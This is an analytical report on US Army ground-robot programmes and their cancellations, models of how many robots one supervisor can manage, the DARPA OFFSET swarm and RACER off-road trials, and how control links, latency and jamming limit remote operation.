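The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), written by a committee of outside scientists and engineers, said that ground robots "will definitely be part of the future Army" and that the question was when. The Army wanted them in the field as early as 2010, but the committee doubted that the technology would be ready in time. It noted that even rudimentary drones, which operate in simpler surroundings, had taken more than 40 years to develop. There was also no agreed way to measure how well a robot's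 software perceived the ground ahead, so engineers could not tell which improvements were most urgent.

When the Army commissioned a study of how soldiers would work with robots, its acting acquisition chief, Kenneth Oscar, wrote that completely autonomous robots were unlikely until about 2020. Until then, he expected, soldiers would have to drive the robots, or let them handle routine parts of a mission and take over at critical moments. The study's panel agreed that full autonomy would not be ready in time (Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues, 2002, *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues*). They asked that the first version of Future Combat Systems include at least robots that could follow a leader and scouts that could work in limited environments. They thought the Army could get both by developing existing technology further.

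Early tests supported the doubts about dates. The Pentagon's fiscal 2004 review of the programme, *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, found that ground robots could travel cross-country at only a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles. In a desert race that DARPA sponsored that year, no driverless vehicle got further than 8 miles along a 142-mile course. The Army did not expect to have prototypes of its own robots to test until fiscal 2008 or 2009.

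The robots were then cancelled over about four years. Most of the dates below come from *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Future Combat Systems starts. One navigation system is to serve up to 13 types of vehicle, nine crewed and four robotic |
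| 2007 | The Army defers the heavy armed robot |
| 2009 | The Pentagon cancels the nine crewed vehicles. The supply and mine-clearing robots, two versions of a vehicle called MULE, go too |
| 2010 | The Army replaces the light armed robot with plans for a multi-purpose one |
| 2011 | The Army cancels the multi-purpose robot and the navigation system |

The Army mostly cited changing needs. Marina Malenic reported in January 2010 that the Army had told Congress the two MULE robots did not meet "rapidly changing threats" or its future missions, and that it would continue with the light armed robot. It gave up that robot within the year. GAO attributes the end of the multi-purpose robot at least partly to users whose priorities kept changing, so nobody could settle what it was for.

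The navigation system is the most informative case because it was supposed to reduce how much people had to drive. By 2011 the contractor had finished about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software. The system had avoided obstacles and followed a lead vehicle over varied terrain, but at moderate speeds below those the Army required. The unfinished software included the hardest parts, which were driving faster and following a soldier on foot without endangering anyone. The Army cancelled the system before independent testers could try it.

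Part of the minimum that Mulgaonkar and colleagues had asked for in 2002 therefore existed nine years later, but no unit had it. The navigation system would probably have failed even the lenient test that Kott and Perconti later applied, since nobody had qualified a finished version. The forecast of a robotic scout was correct because remote control was enough to fulfill it, while off-road self-driving at military speed was much harder to predict.

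### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a 2019 plan for three versions of the vehicle. The light version would weigh up to 10 tons and be expendable. The medium version would weigh 10 to 20 tons and be harder to destroy, and the heavy version would weigh 20 to 30 tons and survive as well as a crewed vehicle. They would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks.

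Operators riding in the crewed vehicles would control the robots. The Army hoped that better navigation and AI might eventually let one operator control several robots, but it gave no number or date, so nobody can score this as a forecast.

The plan had shrunk considerably by 2024. In August 2023 the Army postponed the medium version to concentrate on the light one, and it later settled on a single chassis. In *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*, John (2023) reported that four firms would each build two prototypes by August 2024. The Army planned to choose one firm around March 2025, decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal 2028.

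The driving software was behind too. After the Army assessed off-road autonomy in June 2024, one official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think." The Army's own software package had also run into trouble. Even the Army's most optimistic leaders conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited kinds of missions.

In May 2025 the Army stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025), Textron's Ripsaw 3 had already won the competition and the Army was preparing to sign a contract. But the Army's leaders had to find money for higher priorities, and one official objected to paying a single firm almost $3 million per robot. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake" (Defense Daily, *Collins Slams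 Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*).

By August the Army was asking industry for a cheaper robot, at less than $650,000. Soldiers must be able to drive it by remote control. It should also follow waypoints, follow a leader and stand sentry, but the self-driving equipment must not make it worse at its missions. The Army wants it to reach at least 25 miles per hour (about 40 km/h) off road. In 2002 the National Research Council set the same speed for its example of a supply robot, a "Donkey" that would detect and avoid obstacles by itself. The Army's speed target applies to the vehicle, however, so a soldier might still be driving.

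The Army has meanwhile moved towards smaller contracts and simpler jobs. It gave three firms about $15.5 million to fit commercial self-driving software to existing infantry vehicles, which soldiers were due to evaluate in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). The largest order now projected for a US ground robot is for a cargo carrier. Defense Daily's *Rheinmetall, HDT To Build Prototypes For Next Version Of Army’s Cargo-Carrying Robots* reports that a production contract planned for late fiscal 2027 could cover more than 2,000. Given the history, both the date and the quantity deserve some suspicion.

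### Machines, dates and people

Cancelled programmes are an imperfect test of robotics, because the Pentagon often fails to deliver other equipment too. The Army is on its third attempt to replace the Bradley, a crewed infantry vehicle in service since 1981. It cancelled the first two, including Future Combat Systems, and the third is in doubt after a delay in February 2026, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. GAO (2026) found that the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes since 1990 had wasted billions of dollars and often produced nothing usable. The missed dates may therefore reflect problems with American procurement as much as the robots' limitations. The slow cross-country speeds of 2004 and the disappointing software of 2024 are better evidence about the robots themselves.

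Multiplying probabilities also explains part of the pattern. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a capable robot will exist by a certain year. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the army will have bought thousands by then, and if the army has, a 50% chance that one person can run several. The chance of all three is 16%. A forecast that depends on all three will usually be wrong, even if the first is likely. The 2050 forecasts, in which robots outnumber soldiers and a few people direct them, depend on all three.

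Ukraine's purchases show that a desperate army can acquire ground robots quickly and in large numbers, which fits Kott and Perconti's view that armies buy a technology in quantity once they need it. Forecasts based on the American record could therefore be too pessimistic about how many robots armies will buy.

The evidence is thinnest on staffing, because none of the 81 statements gives the number of people a robot would need, and neither does the goal that Congress set. Forecasters mostly left staffing out, so it would be unfair to say they got it wrong. Oscar's letter came closest to addressing it. The letter correctly predicted that soldiers would still be driving or supervising robots in the years before 2020 and, if anything, was optimistic about what would follow. In a press release that FedScoop quoted in 2020, Shawn McKay, who led a RAND study of automated Army vehicles, said that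 people still had to monitor the road and take over when the software could not cope. In the same FedScoop article, Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned that a commander who no longer has to supervise every truck may have passed the work down to subordinates.

The forecasts that gave dates also all come from one army, and they overlap because Congress defined its goal in terms of Future Combat Systems, so they provide roughly two independent cases. Neither robot programme got far enough for anyone to count its operators and mechanics in regular service.

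## How many robots one person can supervise, and how long they can be left alone

In a 2021 trial, one person commanded a swarm of about 100 small robots in a mock town. In the US Army's experiments with robotic combat vehicles, each robot had two operators. How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each can work alone, how long it takes to help it, and how often several need help at once. Researchers have published many figures on how far robots have driven themselves over rough ground, but very few on how often people had to step in.

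### From neglect time to fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) proposes measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood) gives an equation relating the number of robots one person can operate to how long a robot stays active and how long the person must interact with it.

The reasoning is short. A supervisor spends the interaction time (IT) getting one robot back to an acceptable standard. The robot then works alone for its neglect time (NT), during which the supervisor can help NT/IT other robots. Adding the original robot gives the fan-out (FO):

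FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a supply robot can drive for 9 minutes before it needs help (its neglect time), and helping it takes 1 minute. One person can then supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 robots (the fan-out). A teleoperated robot stops doing its job almost as soon as the driver looks away, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about 1.

Enemy contact can change both how long a robot can be left alone and how long the supervisor takes to help it. If smoke and shell holes confuse the robots, each may need help after 2 minutes, and the supervisor may need 2 minutes to understand its situation. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, then falls to 2/2 + 1 = 2, so the ten robots that one person supervised before contact would need five people.

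*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the formula as an upper limit for identical, independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. The paper also shows why neglect time isn't a fixed property of a robot. It shrinks when the surroundings are cluttered or offer many possible routes, or when the commander sets a higher standard. For example, a commander who needs ammunition by nightfall can ignore a supply robot that has stopped for half an hour, but the same stop needs immediate attention if soldiers at the crossroads are running out.

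For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can wait while the supervisor helps all the others. Suppose three supply robots can each run alone for 15 minutes and an armed robot for 2, and all four then need 1 minute of help. The supervisor would be busy only about half the time. But if all three supply robots need help at once, the armed robot has to wait 3 minutes, longer than it can run alone, so the team fails the check. The check is stricter than necessary, because a supervisor could still cope by returning to the armed robot between helping the others. It does show that one robot needing frequent help can limit a team even when the supervisor has spare time on average.

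### Waiting for a busy supervisor

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT), when a robot needs help but nobody is helping it:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

| Situation | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | WT (minutes) | Fan-out |
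|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet track, immediate help | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Quiet track, delayed help | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Enemy contact, immediate help | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Enemy contact, delayed help | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

On a quiet track, a two-minute wait cuts the number of robots one person can supervise from ten to four, even though the robots are no worse. Halving that wait raises fan-out from 4 to 5.5, while halving the interaction time raises it only to 4.6.

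A robot may wait because its supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong. To compare these delays, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones each, on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the supervisor was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the supervisor had not noticed the problem.

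Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones per person by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's support software. The 36% reduction came with highly automated software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators were therefore on the loop, but they still failed to notice some problems elsewhere.

Another version of the software warned operators about upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Software that reduces one kind of work can therefore take attention away from another.

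The percentages are a rough guide at best, because only three people used each version and the simulated drones could not get stuck in mud as ground robots can. Cummings and Mitchell advise caution in applying the results to other tasks. But a supervisor who can miss a drone loitering in the wrong place can probably also miss a supply robot that is stuck and spinning its wheels.

Waiting time also depends on how many robots the supervisor has. If the quiet-track robots' neglect times vary randomly around 9 minutes and their interaction times around 1 minute, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about two minutes for a team of ten, even if the supervisor never misses an alert. With six robots, the average wait falls to about 43 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of about six. Six is therefore a more realistic limit than ten for an attentive supervisor, and four is plausible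 for one who is sometimes slow to notice alerts.

### When all the robots need help at once

Averages can hide the moments that matter most in battle. If shelling stops all ten robots at once and the supervisor takes 2 minutes to rescue each one, the last robot waits 18 minutes. If this happens once in an eight-hour shift, the rescues take only 20 minutes, or about 4% of the supervisor's time, so on average the supervisor would seem to have plenty of time to spare.

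The same difficulty affects a recent estimate for robots that learn to handle objects. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a single robot ran and how long an operator spent intervening in each of four tasks. With ten robots, one operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. That is well below 70%, the level at which operators start to perform significantly worse, according to studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell. But nobody ran ten robots together, and *Reverse to Advance* cautions that the averages don't limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long the waits could be. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help.

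Robots can easily pause and wait for help in a laboratory, but in the field several may need it at once. Ten supply robots on the same track may reach a flooded dip within minutes of one another, and those behind the first can't get past. Enemy action and shared software faults also tend to affect several robots together. An army could spread the robots across different routes and times, or keep a second supervisor in reserve. If each robot needed two minutes of help, two supervisors working in parallel would cut the wait for the last of the ten from 18 minutes to 8.

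The supervisor also has to judge how long each robot can safely be ignored. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its supervisor thinks it can. In a study testing the paper's model, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The bigger the gap between the robot's ability and the supervisor's estimate of it, the further the real number fell below the theoretical limit.

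For example, a supervisor who checks every 4 minutes on a robot that could run for 9 has an effective fan-out of 5 instead of 10. If the supervisor thinks the robot can run for 15 minutes, it may be stuck for 6 minutes before anyone checks on it. Better software therefore won't raise fan-out much until supervisors learn how far they can rely on it.

### One hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The strongest evidence that one person can command a large group of robots comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms in mock towns on US military bases and held its final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

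Before each mission, the team wrote a plan and tested it in simulation. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and launched the plan in stages. The commander could also order extra tactics, such as surveying a particular building. Software then chose nearby robots with suitable equipment, and the robots planned their own routes. When robots blocked one another, they usually tried to clear the blockage themselves before the commander intervened.

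The swarm could be so much larger than the fan-out formula suggests because the commander gave orders to groups, and many of the robots were interchangeable. At one point, a single tactic was meant to assign close to 60 vehicles. If such an order took 2 minutes to prepare, that would be only 2 seconds per vehicle. Kott and Stump's proposal for robots that volunteer at random for a task also relies on giving one order to many interchangeable robots. This approach is less useful for supply robots delivering to ten different places, or for armed robots that each watch a different road.

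Most of the swarm could fly. On 16 November, for example, the team had 81 drones and ten ground robots, and 30 simulated vehicles joined later in the shift. The ground robots were small rovers that cost about $3,600 each and could often use the town's roads. The exercise is therefore fairly weak evidence about supervising a hundred heavy vehicles as they cross fields and ditches.

The simulated enemy was much easier to recognise than a real one. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, represented hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and other objects. A robot's camera read the tag, and software looked up what it represented. Robots and some of the tags used Bluetooth to "neutralise" each other. A robot that read a tag correctly could easily tell a fighter from a civilian, and the commander did not have to study a blurred figure before deciding whether to shoot. Adams and colleagues expect that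 real perception might increase the commander's workload because it produces false identifications.

They also assumed that the commander would have reliable, low-latency data links, but the network failed repeatedly. A commander recalled that they "were flying blind" during one period when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

Two people took turns as commander, except in the last shift, when they shared the job. Both had worked on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. They used its interface three to eight hours a week. Ordinary soldiers who had taken a short course might find the work considerably harder.

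### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. The estimates covered 12 shifts, four of them entirely virtual because rain had forced the team indoors. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or 3.1%, were above the threshold for overload (Adams and colleagues report 3.2%). At five seconds per estimate, that is about half an hour of overload in total.

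The share of estimates indicating overload was much higher at the busiest time. For 35 minutes on 16 November, the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible while visitors watched, and 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) indicated overload. The share fell to 4.7% after the visitors left. A commander can be comfortable for most of an exercise but overloaded when the tempo rises, which is also when an enemy would probably attack.

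In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams said the overload occurred frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. A supply robot could probably wait that long, but the armed robot at the crossroads might have to act without its supervisor or hold fire, because an attacker there may be in view for five seconds.

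The longest spell of overload came when hardly any robots were moving and the commander was trying to get the system working again after network and software failures. The number of vehicles was a poor guide to workload in other shifts too. One commander was overloaded in 9.5% of workload estimates while running 26 simulated vehicles, but in only 0.5% on a day with around 90 real ones. Missing voice data make the two shifts hard to compare precisely, but the difference is large.

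Both commanders said choosing individual robots by hand increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose, because it might launch a real drone instead of a simulated one near the safety crew. Workload depended less on the size of the swarm than on whether the commander could give an order to a group and trust the software with the details.

The workload figures are uncertain, so the 3.2% could be too high or too low. The researchers expected visual workload to be one of the main demands on the commander, but they could not measure it because the headset had no eye tracker. They instead used average values from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress seems to have made the estimates of physical workload too high.

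The ratio of one commander to 100 robots also leaves out the people who supported the exercise. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, others swapped drone batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive "neutralised" drones. OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large group of mostly airborne robots, but much weaker evidence that one person can approve each use of force, because nobody at Fort Campbell had to make that judgment from a camera image.

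### Smaller tests since OFFSET

Some later research has returned to small experiments that isolate one part of the problem. In *From One to Many* (2024), people sat beside a 2.2 by 1.6 metre arena and used a single button to try to stop small robots from leaving it. Between one and 15 of the robots moved at random for up to five minutes. This is a simple way to study how the number of moving robots affects the person watching them, but it leaves out terrain, a control link and an enemy.

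In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants steered a swarm either by teleoperation or through a "shepherding" interface, which needed less low-level control. On a 21-point scale, they rated their workload at an average of 11.87 with teleoperation and 9.66 with shepherding, a reduction of about 19%. Whether the swarm kept close together made no significant difference. The robot helper took over only part of the job, because participants still had to watch the shape of the group and decide when to change commands.

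That saving is useful, but it would not let one person go from supervising two robots to supervising 50. For that, robots must need help much less often, which for ground robots depends largely on how well they drive.

### How long rough ground leaves a robot alone

From 2021, DARPA tried to improve off-road driving in a programme called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). In the first phase, DARPA wanted vehicles to average 18 km/h with no more than one intervention every 2 km, and in the second, 29 km/h with no more than one every 10 km. The teams could not use maps from earlier runs and had to expect poor or missing satellite positioning.

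Under these goals, the neglect time would be nearly 7 minutes in the first phase (2 km at 18 km/h) and about 21 minutes in the second (10 km at 29 km/h). If each intervention took 2 minutes, the formula would give about four robots per person in the first phase and 11 in the second, before allowing for any time robots spend waiting for the operator.

One person can supervise more robots if they move slowly. At a walking pace of 4 km/h, one intervention every 10 km means two and a half hours between problems, which gives a theoretical fan-out of 76. But this assumes that the supervisor can solve every problem from a desk. Suppose one problem in ten needs a tow that takes 2 hours of the supervisor's time. The average interaction time rises from 2 minutes to nearly 14, and fan-out falls to about 12. A separate recovery crew could do the towing, but the army would then have to count that crew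 among the people supporting the robots.

DARPA's trials show how far the driving software had come by late 2023.

| | Experiment 3, March 2023 | Experiment 4, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mojave Desert, California | Military training areas in Texas |
| Runs | More than 55 | More than 30 |
| Length of each run | About 4 to 11 miles (6 to 18 km) | 3 to 10 miles (5 to 16 km) |
| Total distance | 246 miles (396 km) | More than 150 miles (about 240 km) |
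| Top speed | About 25 mph (40 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) |

DARPA's *RACER's Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* (2023) reports that RACER vehicles drove 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course in the Mojave. They averaged 10 mph (16 km/h), well below the top speed and slightly below the goal for the first phase. The trial was the first RACER experiment to include vehicles with nobody aboard, and a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle. The robots drove themselves, but the trial did not reduce the number of people per robot.

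The Texas trial was a better test of unfamiliar ground. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the two teams had never operated in the area or seen sensor data from it, and had no practice before the official runs. The vehicles drove among trees, rocks, hidden ditches and creek crossings, and did equally well at night. DARPA also drove a 12-ton tracked vehicle more than 30 miles, but it was following a route, which is easier than finding one.

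Neither announcement gives an intervention rate, so neglect time and fan-out cannot be calculated from these trials. DARPA says only that the teams reduced their interaction with the vehicles in the Mojave. The length of the runs gives limited evidence of neglect time, because a vehicle that covered 10 miles at 10 mph without help would have a neglect time of at least an hour on that course, while one that needed help four times would have a neglect time of about 12 minutes.

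The programme then moved closer to military use. DARPA's *RACER's Finish Line* (2026) describes an October 2025 demonstration in which Army engineers put a mine-clearing charge on the heavy vehicle. In November, soldiers sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in an exercise against other troops. DARPA's programme manager, Stuart Young, spoke of robots replacing scouts who would otherwise go 12 to 15 km into enemy territory. He also said engineers could now retrain the software for new terrain in a day, down from weeks.

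DARPA says that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in its final tests. This is impressive progress, and a sergeant who used the system said it was working very well for what his unit needed. But DARPA's announcement again omits the intervention rate, the failure rate, and the number of soldiers and engineers who supported each vehicle. Trials in which soldiers have no help from the manufacturer are a harder test of whether a unit can manage alone.

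Even if robots met the goal for the second phase, they would need help on most long trips. If interventions happen at random and average one every 10 km, a robot has a 37% chance of completing the 10 km drive to the crossroads unaided and a 22% chance of completing a 15 km reconnaissance trip. To complete the longer trip unaided nine times in ten, it would have to average about 140 km between interventions. One intervention every 10 km may be acceptable when the supervisor has a working radio, but it is far too many for a robot that has to finish its mission out of contact.

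### Why speed and unfamiliar ground are difficult

*RoadRunner M&M* (2024) explains some of the limits of X-Racer, off-road driving software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the RACER teams. The software could map the height of the ground confidently only near the vehicle. Farther away, the laser sensor returned too few points, and the software filled the gaps with crude estimates. It also took about half a second to work out from sensor data whether the ground was passable. At 30 mph, the vehicle travels nearly 7 metres in that time.

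The paper proposes using camera images to predict the ground farther ahead, much as a human driver guesses what lies beyond a gap in the bushes. DARPA says RACER's final software also predicts what it cannot yet see and becomes more cautious when it is uncertain. This should lengthen neglect time, but a robot that slows at every doubtful patch may arrive late, which a commander with a strict timetable might count as a failure.

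Some trials give the vehicle a map of the terrain in advance, so they don't test whether it can sense the ground for itself. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size off-road vehicle had a detailed 3D model of the terrain and its obstacles, and satellite positioning accurate to about 4 cm. This is a sensible way to study how to control a vehicle without rolling it over, but it gives little idea of how long the vehicle could drive alone on ground that shells had just churned up. This limitation matters in the field too, because an autonomous supply route in Ukraine also relied on advance mapping.

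Driverless cars show how much a mapped and orderly road helps. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in November 2026. It also reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

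A track near the front is more like the construction closure than the ordinary street, but with obstacles placed deliberately by the enemy. Kott told a conference in 2018 that moving around a battlefield was harder than driving on roads by "orders of magnitude" (C4ISRNET, 2018). Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since then, but their safety record on roads still can't be used to predict how safely a vehicle would drive off-road.

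### Two operators for each combat robot

The US Army's experiments with robotic combat vehicles used many more people per robot than at Fort Campbell. In a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers in two modified Bradleys operated four robots converted from M113 troop carriers. According to the Army's news service, each Bradley carried a driver, a gunner, and four soldiers in the back who operated two of the robots. That is two operators per robot, or a fan-out of one-half, without counting the Bradley's crew or any mechanics.

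These robots were experimental stand-ins that the Army used to learn how soldiers might use such vehicles, so the ratio is not a limit on what later robots could achieve. It is still a useful starting point because each robot created two jobs, driving it and handling its sensors and weapon.

Better off-road software mainly reduces the work of driving. If it eliminated the driver, the Army would need one operator per robot instead of two. If each remaining operator could watch four robots, the Army would need only a quarter of an operator per robot. But whether one operator can watch four robots depends on how many possible targets the robots find at the height of an attack, which better driving does not reduce.

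## What happens when the control link fails

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise assume that the person can contact any robot that needs help. At the front, hills, trees, jammers and drone strikes break the control link, sometimes for seconds and sometimes permanently. How much this matters depends on what the person was using the link for. Remote driving needs continuous video with very little delay, but an order to go to a crossroads takes less data than a text message.

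### What the link has to carry

A remotely driven vehicle typically sends its driver 8 to 50 megabits per second (Mbps), according to *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of research on remote driving. Camera pictures alone take about 8 Mbps. The driver's commands take 0.25 to 5 Mbps.

Delay matters as much as capacity. The review concludes that a total delay below 170 milliseconds hardly affects the driver and that 250 to 300 is still acceptable. Above 300 milliseconds driving becomes difficult, and above about 700 it is almost impossible. With a delay of a second or more, drivers often move the vehicle a little, wait to see the result and move again. A better radio can remove only part of the delay, because in the review's example figures the camera, video compression, screen and vehicle controls take up roughly 130 to 175 milliseconds before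 the radio adds anything.

Driving performance can collapse suddenly as the delay grows. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested whether a software driver could keep a simulated car in its lane at 30 km/h using only delayed video. It completed every route with a delay of 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half with a delay of 225 milliseconds. A human driver might do better by anticipating the bends. However, the simulated delay was constant, and earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) indicates that a small, steady delay is easier to cope with than one that varies a lot.

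Driving slowly reduces how far a vehicle travels during a delay. In 225 milliseconds, a car at 30 km/h travels nearly 2 metres, while a supply robot at walking pace travels about 25 centimetres. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), researchers drove a real car over a mobile network. The car could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond to the steering wheel, and they considered driving this way safe only below 20 km/h.

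The other forms of control need far less data. A supervisor who approves a detour or a shot may need only a still picture. In a task order, two map coordinates accurate to about a centimetre fit into eight bytes. Adding a time, a task code and security checks might bring the message to 100 bytes. The table compares the three forms of control for the supply robot's five-hour round trip, assuming each picture is 200 kilobytes.

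| Form of control | What the robot and its supervisor exchange | Data over five hours | Delay the task can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Continuous video at 8 Mbps | 18 gigabytes | Up to about 0.3 seconds |
| Approval | One picture every ten minutes | 6 megabytes | Seconds or minutes, depending on the decision |
| Task orders and status reports | One 100-byte message a minute | 30 kilobytes | Often several minutes |

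Moving from driving to approval cuts the data by a factor of 3,000, and moving to task orders cuts it by a further factor of 200. Feng and colleagues mean this reduction when they describe supervised autonomy as a shift from continuous control to intermittent supervision.

Autonomy saves bandwidth only while the robot drives itself well. When it gets stuck and a person has to steer it out, the link must carry full video again, even if the robot is in a ditch. Peak demand per robot therefore hardly falls, although a group of robots can share the capacity. Ten teleoperated robots need ten video feeds, or about 80 Mbps in total, but ten self-driving robots under one supervisor need only one feed, because the supervisor can rescue only one robot at a time.

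### What cuts a link near the ground

In 2024, US soldiers tested prototype Robotic Combat Vehicles at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert. Five soldiers, a driver and two pairs of operators, rode in one vehicle and controlled two robots ahead of them. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* reports that the control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of its robots in open country. Among trees or buildings, the distance could shrink to 500 metres. At that range, enemy guns and anti-tank missiles that can hit the robots can often hit the crew too.

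The Army had expected this problem. In 2020 one of its officers gave a rule of thumb, reported in Breaking Defense, that the link should reach at least half as far as the control vehicle's main weapon. The crew could then shoot at whatever the robot found while staying clear of any ambushes and minefields it ran into. For a weapon with a 3 km range, the link would need to reach 1.5 km, which the 2024 radios could manage in much open country but not in woods.

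Other users have had similar trouble. Dense woodland repeatedly interfered with control and data at a May 2026 exercise in Latvia involving hundreds of ground robots, according to Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity*. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a former user of bomb-disposal robots recalls that losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was the team's most common cause of mission failure. The team leader, whom the robot was supposed to protect, then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

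An enemy can also time its jamming, which is a problem for the Army's 2020 plan. Under that plan, robots would drive themselves to the front, and people would take over by remote control as the robots closed with the enemy, because people were better at steering them from cover to cover under fire. This divides the work sensibly by skill, but it requires the best link when the enemy is most likely to attack it.

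Even a working link can be dangerous to use, because an enemy with direction-finding receivers can locate and shell a transmitter, whether it belongs to the robot or its operators. AFCEA reports that radio makers working with the US Army were trying to make their sets harder to detect as well as harder to jam. Sending less data also reduces the risk. At 1 Mbps, the 300 short messages in the table would take about a quarter of a second to transmit, compared with five hours of transmission for continuous video. Real radios also send signals to stay synchronised, so the true difference would be smaller. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who led the requirements work for the combat robots, suggested that robots and their controllers could transmit almost nothing for parts of a mission.

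### Relays, satellites and cables

None of the direct links in the 2024 trials would cover the full 10 km track from the depot to the crossroads. Armies have several ways to extend their range.

| Connection | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relay drone | Sends signals over most hills and trees | Its battery runs down, and the enemy can shoot it down or jam it |
| Mesh radio | Each radio passes on its neighbours' messages, so the operator needs no direct line of sight to the robot | Each hop adds delay and uses shared capacity |
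| Satellite terminal | Works however far away the operator is | It adds delay, and trees or jamming can interrupt it |
| Fibre-optic cable | Carries video without radio, so the enemy cannot jam it or locate it by its emissions | It can snag or break, and the length on the reel limits the trip |

A relay drone works well on open ground but less well in woods. When the drone hovers 100 metres up and 1 km away from a robot whose antenna is 2 metres high, a 10-metre tree blocks the signal only if it stands within about 80 metres of the robot. Farmland may have no tree that close, but the Latvian woods would usually have several.

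Four mesh radio relays could cover the 10 km track with hops of 2 km, but the army would need 19 with hops of 500 metres. If each hop works 99% of the time, independently of the others, a single chain of five hops works about 95% of the time and a chain of 20 about 82%. A true mesh would do better because it can send messages around a broken radio, but only if the army supplies extra radios and keeps them charged.

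Ukrainian units put Starlink terminals on ground robots because satellite links solve the problem of distance. But the terminals rely on GPS for their position. In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, a member of a Ukrainian evacuation unit explains that trees and jamming make Starlink less reliable and that heavy jamming can cut it off completely. The terminals are also easy to damage. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026) reports that soldiers who recovered a robot near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, found a damaged wheel and no Starlink.

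Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the US Army's ground combat programmes in 2024, worried more about delay. He said satellites might add more than about 250 milliseconds, enough to make soldiers oversteer a robot from a control vehicle moving at 20 miles per hour. At that speed a robot travels more than 2 metres in a quarter of a second. Dean thought the delay would not matter in most situations, but that during a fast attack it could cause a shot to miss its target and hit something else.

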